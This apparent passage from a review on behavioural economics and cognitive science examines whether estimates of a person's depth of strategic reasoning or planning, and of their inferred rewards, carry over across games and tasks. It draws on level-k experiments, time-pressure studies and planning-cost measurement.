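In the simplest undercutting game, both players choose a number from 1 to 7. A choice of 4 beats 5, 6 and 7, while 3 beats 4, 2 beats 3, and 1 beats 2. The winner takes $10 from the loser. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random and picks 4, a level-2 player expects a 4 and picks 3, and a level-3 player picks 2. A player who follows this reasoning to its end picks 1.

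In the guessing games, each player tries to match a given multiple of the other's guess. In one game, a player chooses a number from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times the opponent's guess, which can be from 300 to 900. A level-1 player expects the opponent to guess 600, the average of that range, and so guesses 420. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who would expect a guess of 300 and aim for 1.3 times that, or 390. The level-2 player therefore guesses 273.

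The researchers estimated one level for each student in each family of games. They also estimated a level from every single game, to see how stable levels were within a family. The table shows how often a student had the same level in both of the games or families compared. It also shows how often pairs of students kept or reversed their order. (The remaining pairs were tied at least once.)

| Comparison | Same level | Same level expected by chance | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in reverse order |
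|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting against guessing | 27.3 percent | 29.4 percent | 22.7 percent | 25.0 percent |
| Between undercutting games | 57.6 percent | 26.3 percent | 45.3 percent | 13.2 percent |
| Between guessing games | 34.7 percent | 31.1 percent | 22.2 percent | 19.9 percent |

Students' levels of reasoning and their rank order were both fairly stable within the undercutting games, but neither carried over to the guessing games. Knowing which of two students reasoned further in the undercutting games did not help predict which would reason further in the guessing games.

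The low stability within the guessing games makes the result harder to interpret. If a student's level in one guessing game hardly predicts their level in the next, we shouldn't expect it to predict much about a different family of games. Only 14 percent of guesses exactly matched the choice of a level above 0, compared with 49 percent in an earlier experiment with similar guessing games. Players in that experiment had the same level in two games 42 percent of the time. They also received longer instructions and were tested on whether they understood how to respond to an opponent's guess. Georganas and colleagues suggest that these features may have prompted people to reason in levels, while many of their own students may have chosen in some other way.

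A player's level can also depend on what they believe about the opponent, as it does for listeners who think a child is speaking. The students played each game against the highest and the lowest scorer on a set of short tests, and some changed their strategy against the stronger opponent. So the level an observer infers may be only a lower limit on how many rounds of reasoning a player can do. The same is true in a maze, where someone who finds an exit two steps away may have no reason to look further.

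The tests predicted a student's level poorly. They included questions from an intelligence test, a memory test, the Cognitive Reflection Test (three questions whose obvious answer is wrong) and a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes. The eye test was related to levels in the undercutting games, and the reflection test was related to levels in the guessing games, but no test was related to both.

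### Inconsistency between closely related games

A later working paper, *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, relies less on fitted levels. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues had people play four versions of each of five kinds of game and looked at which payoffs the players responded to.

In one kind of game, two players choose prices from 110 to 200. The player with the lower price earns that price, and the other earns 20 or 80 percent of it. This percentage can differ between the players. A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose a price at random, so only their own percentage matters. A level-2 player tries to undercut a level-1 opponent, whose price depends on the opponent's percentage. If random prices are all equally likely, the two levels choose as follows.

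| Own percentage | Opponent's percentage | Level-1 price | Level-2 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 80 | 110 | 160 |
| 80 | 20 | 170 | 110 |
| 80 | 80 | 170 | 160 |

Three of the five kinds of game allow this comparison. In each of the three, only about 20 percent of people consistently responded like a level-1 or a level-2 player. Almost nobody fitted the same level in all three.

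Random errors could make a consistent player look inconsistent, so the researchers also fitted models with noisy choices. These still assigned 89 percent of people to types that switch between levels. About 43 percent drew a new level for every game, much as the L-IBM draws a new budget at every step. Another 46 percent kept one level within a kind of game but drew a new one for each new kind. For this second group, an estimate would carry over only to a very similar task. When the researchers forced everyone to have a single level, the model attributed much more of people's behaviour to noise and somewhat overestimated their levels.

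The group was much more predictable than its members. A model fitted to four kinds of game did well at predicting the overall distribution of choices in the fifth. This helps in designing a product for a whole population, but a tutor who wants to know how far one pupil thinks ahead needs evidence about that pupil in the task at hand.

Both experiments measure reasoning about other people, which is quite different from searching a maze or a road network. They are good evidence against assuming that an inferred depth carries over to other tasks, but they do not show that search depth is equally unstable.

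### How time and difficulty change the depth

Perhaps people set their planning depth by a rule, and the rule carries over to other tasks even though the depth varies. Research on planning in a single task gives this idea some support.

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, studied how time pressure affects planning depth. Players made two choices in a row, each between two pictures, and ended up in one of four final states. Each choice led to its usual next state 70 percent of the time and to another state otherwise. One final state contained a reward, which moved about every five rounds on average.

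A player's response to a surprising transition shows how far ahead they plan. Suppose the first choice leads to its usual state, and the second leads to an unusual final state that holds a reward. A player who plans both steps knows that this final state is easier to reach through the other first choice, so they switch in the next round. A player who plans only one step ahead has learned that the middle state led to a reward, so they repeat their first choice to return to it.

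The researchers randomly divided 30 students into two groups of 15, giving one group two seconds for each choice and the other 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed two-step and one-step planning, but the hurried group relied more on one-step planning (p < 0.01). The raw choices were mostly consistent with this. The unhurried group showed stronger signs of two-step planning after both rewarded and unrewarded rounds, but the hurried group showed stronger signs of one-step planning only after rewarded rounds.

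The groups contained different people, so the experiment shows that time pressure changes the average depth but doesn't show whether a given person reacts the same way each time. In a small test of rank order within each group, people who relied more on one-step planning at the first choice also relied more on habit, with no planning at all, at the second. Keramati and colleagues interpret this as a trait that shows at both stages. But both estimates come from one session of one task, so the pattern could also have arisen because some students were tired that day.

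Because all the rewards came at the end, the one-step planners also depended on values they had learned from earlier rounds. In an unfamiliar task, people have no such values. The same person could therefore plan just as deeply there but do much worse, and an observer could mistake this for shallower planning.

A task's difficulty also seems to affect how far ahead people plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people 90 puzzles on a phone. Each puzzle was a grid with several gems, and the player had 60 seconds to find a path through all of them without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and the player had to plan for up to eight gems at once.

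The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the 65 who tried at least 80 puzzles. They compared how many gems people collected before first turning back with the results of eight simulated planners, which planned for one to eight gems. For puzzles of each difficulty, the planner that most often fitted best was the shallowest one that could solve them. A depth that varied with the puzzle also described people better than any fixed depth. The pattern was the same in the half of the puzzles worth double points.

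The evidence is weaker once the planners can make random moves. These noisy planners fitted people's choices better, but a fixed depth of eight then did about as well as a depth that changed with the puzzle. Fitting the data also required more noise on harder puzzles. People may therefore have always tried to plan for all the gems and made more mistakes when this was hard. They also preferred well-connected points in the grid, which may have kept them out of dead ends without any deep planning.

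If people did adapt, Eluchans and colleagues suggest that they may start with a shallow plan and deepen it until they find a solution. Someone who follows this rule might have a depth of two in an easy puzzle and seven in a hard one, so the estimated depth would depend more on the puzzle than on the person. The analysis pools everyone's choices, so it cannot show whether individuals differ in how they adapt. The researchers also leave open whether the result applies to other tasks.

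### A rule for spending effort

One such rule is to keep planning as long as another step is worth the effort. In the maze, suppose the first step of looking ahead improves either person's expected result by 8 points, and the next three improve it by 4, 2 and 1. On the road, the first four steps are worth 2.5 points each and the fifth only 0.5. If each step takes Maria 1.5 points of effort and Tom 3, they plan as follows.

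| Person | Cost of each step | Depth in the maze | Depth on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Tom | 3 | 2 | 0 |

On the road, Maria looks further ahead than she did in the maze, and Tom stops looking ahead at all, although neither has changed the rule or the cost.

An observer who saw only the maze could predict Maria's depth on the road but not Tom's. Maria's depth of three implies that each step of planning costs her between 1 and 2 points, so she will plan all four worthwhile steps on the road. Tom's depth of two implies a cost between 2 and 4, so on the road he will look four steps ahead if his cost is below 2.5 and not at all if it is higher. To find out which, the observer could raise all the rewards in the maze by a quarter, so that the third step is worth 2.5. If Tom still stops after two steps, his cost is at least 2.5.

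This rule also predicts that the rank order will never reverse, because the person who finds reasoning easier never stops first. The frequent reversals between undercutting and guessing games so count against its simplest form. Reversals might still occur if a person finds one kind of reasoning easier than another, or if people gain different amounts from it. A chess expert who immediately recognizes a good move, for example, gains little from searching further. Cooper and colleagues did find that people tended to choose higher levels when the extra reasoning paid more, as the rule predicts.

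*Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) measures such costs with a game in which a player guides a spider through a web three steps deep. Before moving, the player can click on points in the web to see what they are worth. The clicks make the planning visible, and the game specifies the reward. The model infers several costs, including a fixed cost for each click and an extra cost for each further step ahead.

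When Felso fitted the model to simulated players with known costs, the estimated and true costs of looking further ahead had a correlation of 0.77. To test the method on people, Felso made 335 players wait after each click. One group, for example, waited 2 seconds plus 5 seconds for every step ahead, for a total of 7, 12 or 17 seconds. Players also completed a block of rounds without waits.

With the waiting times, people checked the furthest points less often, and the average inferred cost of looking ahead rose from 1.07 to 1.61. The method can therefore detect an increase in this cost for a group. The evidence for individuals is mixed. Felso reports that the method reliably recovers differences in this cost for around 70 percent of people, but the inferred costs explained only 2 percent of the variation in the extra cost the experiment imposed. Adding the model's other parameters raised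 this to 13 percent.

In a further study of about 700 people, the inferred costs did not predict how much people said they plan or think about the future, after controlling for age, gender and intelligence. One possible reason is that the costs are not stable. Felso acknowledges that the research does not test whether a person would have the same costs later or in a different context, so it does not establish whether the rank order or the rule carries over.

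A test of the rule would have to follow the same people across tasks. It could work like this:

1. Each person does two different planning tasks, and repeats both some weeks later to show how stable the estimates are.
2. The researchers vary the difficulty, the rewards and the time available in both tasks.
3. They fit each person's rule to the first task and use it to predict that person's depth under every condition of the second.
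4. They compare these predictions with three simpler ones, which are the person's depth from the first task, the average depth of other people in the second task, and a rule with the same costs for everyone.

The last comparison matters most to a helper. If a rule with the same costs for everyone predicts just as well, the rule carries over, but the helper has learned nothing specific about Maria from watching her in the maze. Felso's waiting times would be a good way to vary the cost, because an extra five seconds per step is the same delay in any task.

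Without such a test, researchers can easily find a rule that fits after the fact. Larger budgets in chess games with longer time controls fit the rule "plan more when there is more time." But in Kim and colleagues' tasks, pedestrians planned less deeply near vehicles while drivers planned more deeply, so the rule "plan less when a car is close" would fail for the drivers. A rule that weighs the effort of planning against its benefit could explain both results, but only if someone measured how much planning helps in each situation instead of choosing values that fit.

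### Using the old reward with a new depth

None of these experiments shows whether an inferred reward carries over, because the researchers set the payoffs themselves. In a joint estimate, an error in the reward can hide an error in the depth. For example, rewards that Yao and colleagues fitted with the wrong discount factors often failed in altered tasks.

Giving people more time could expose such a mistake. In the original two-exit layout, an agent that values orange at 3 but looks only two steps ahead acts just like one that values orange at 0 and looks four steps ahead. Suppose that, with more time, the agent goes to blue on 12 percent of walks instead of 73 percent. An observer who had inferred the short look-ahead can explain the change by raising the depth to four and keeping the reward the same. An observer who had inferred that orange is worth 0 cannot explain it at any depth, because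 an agent with that reward never has a reason to prefer orange.

To test whether a reward carries over to another task, researchers could compare a model that keeps the old reward and re-estimates only the depth with one that re-estimates both. If the first predicts new choices about as well as the second, the reward has carried over. A reward can carry over only if both tasks involve the things it describes. The weights a driver gives to progress, comfort and safety when merging might also apply at a roundabout. A chess player's wish to win does not indicate how much they value any of these, so a driving aid would have to learn that from other evidence.
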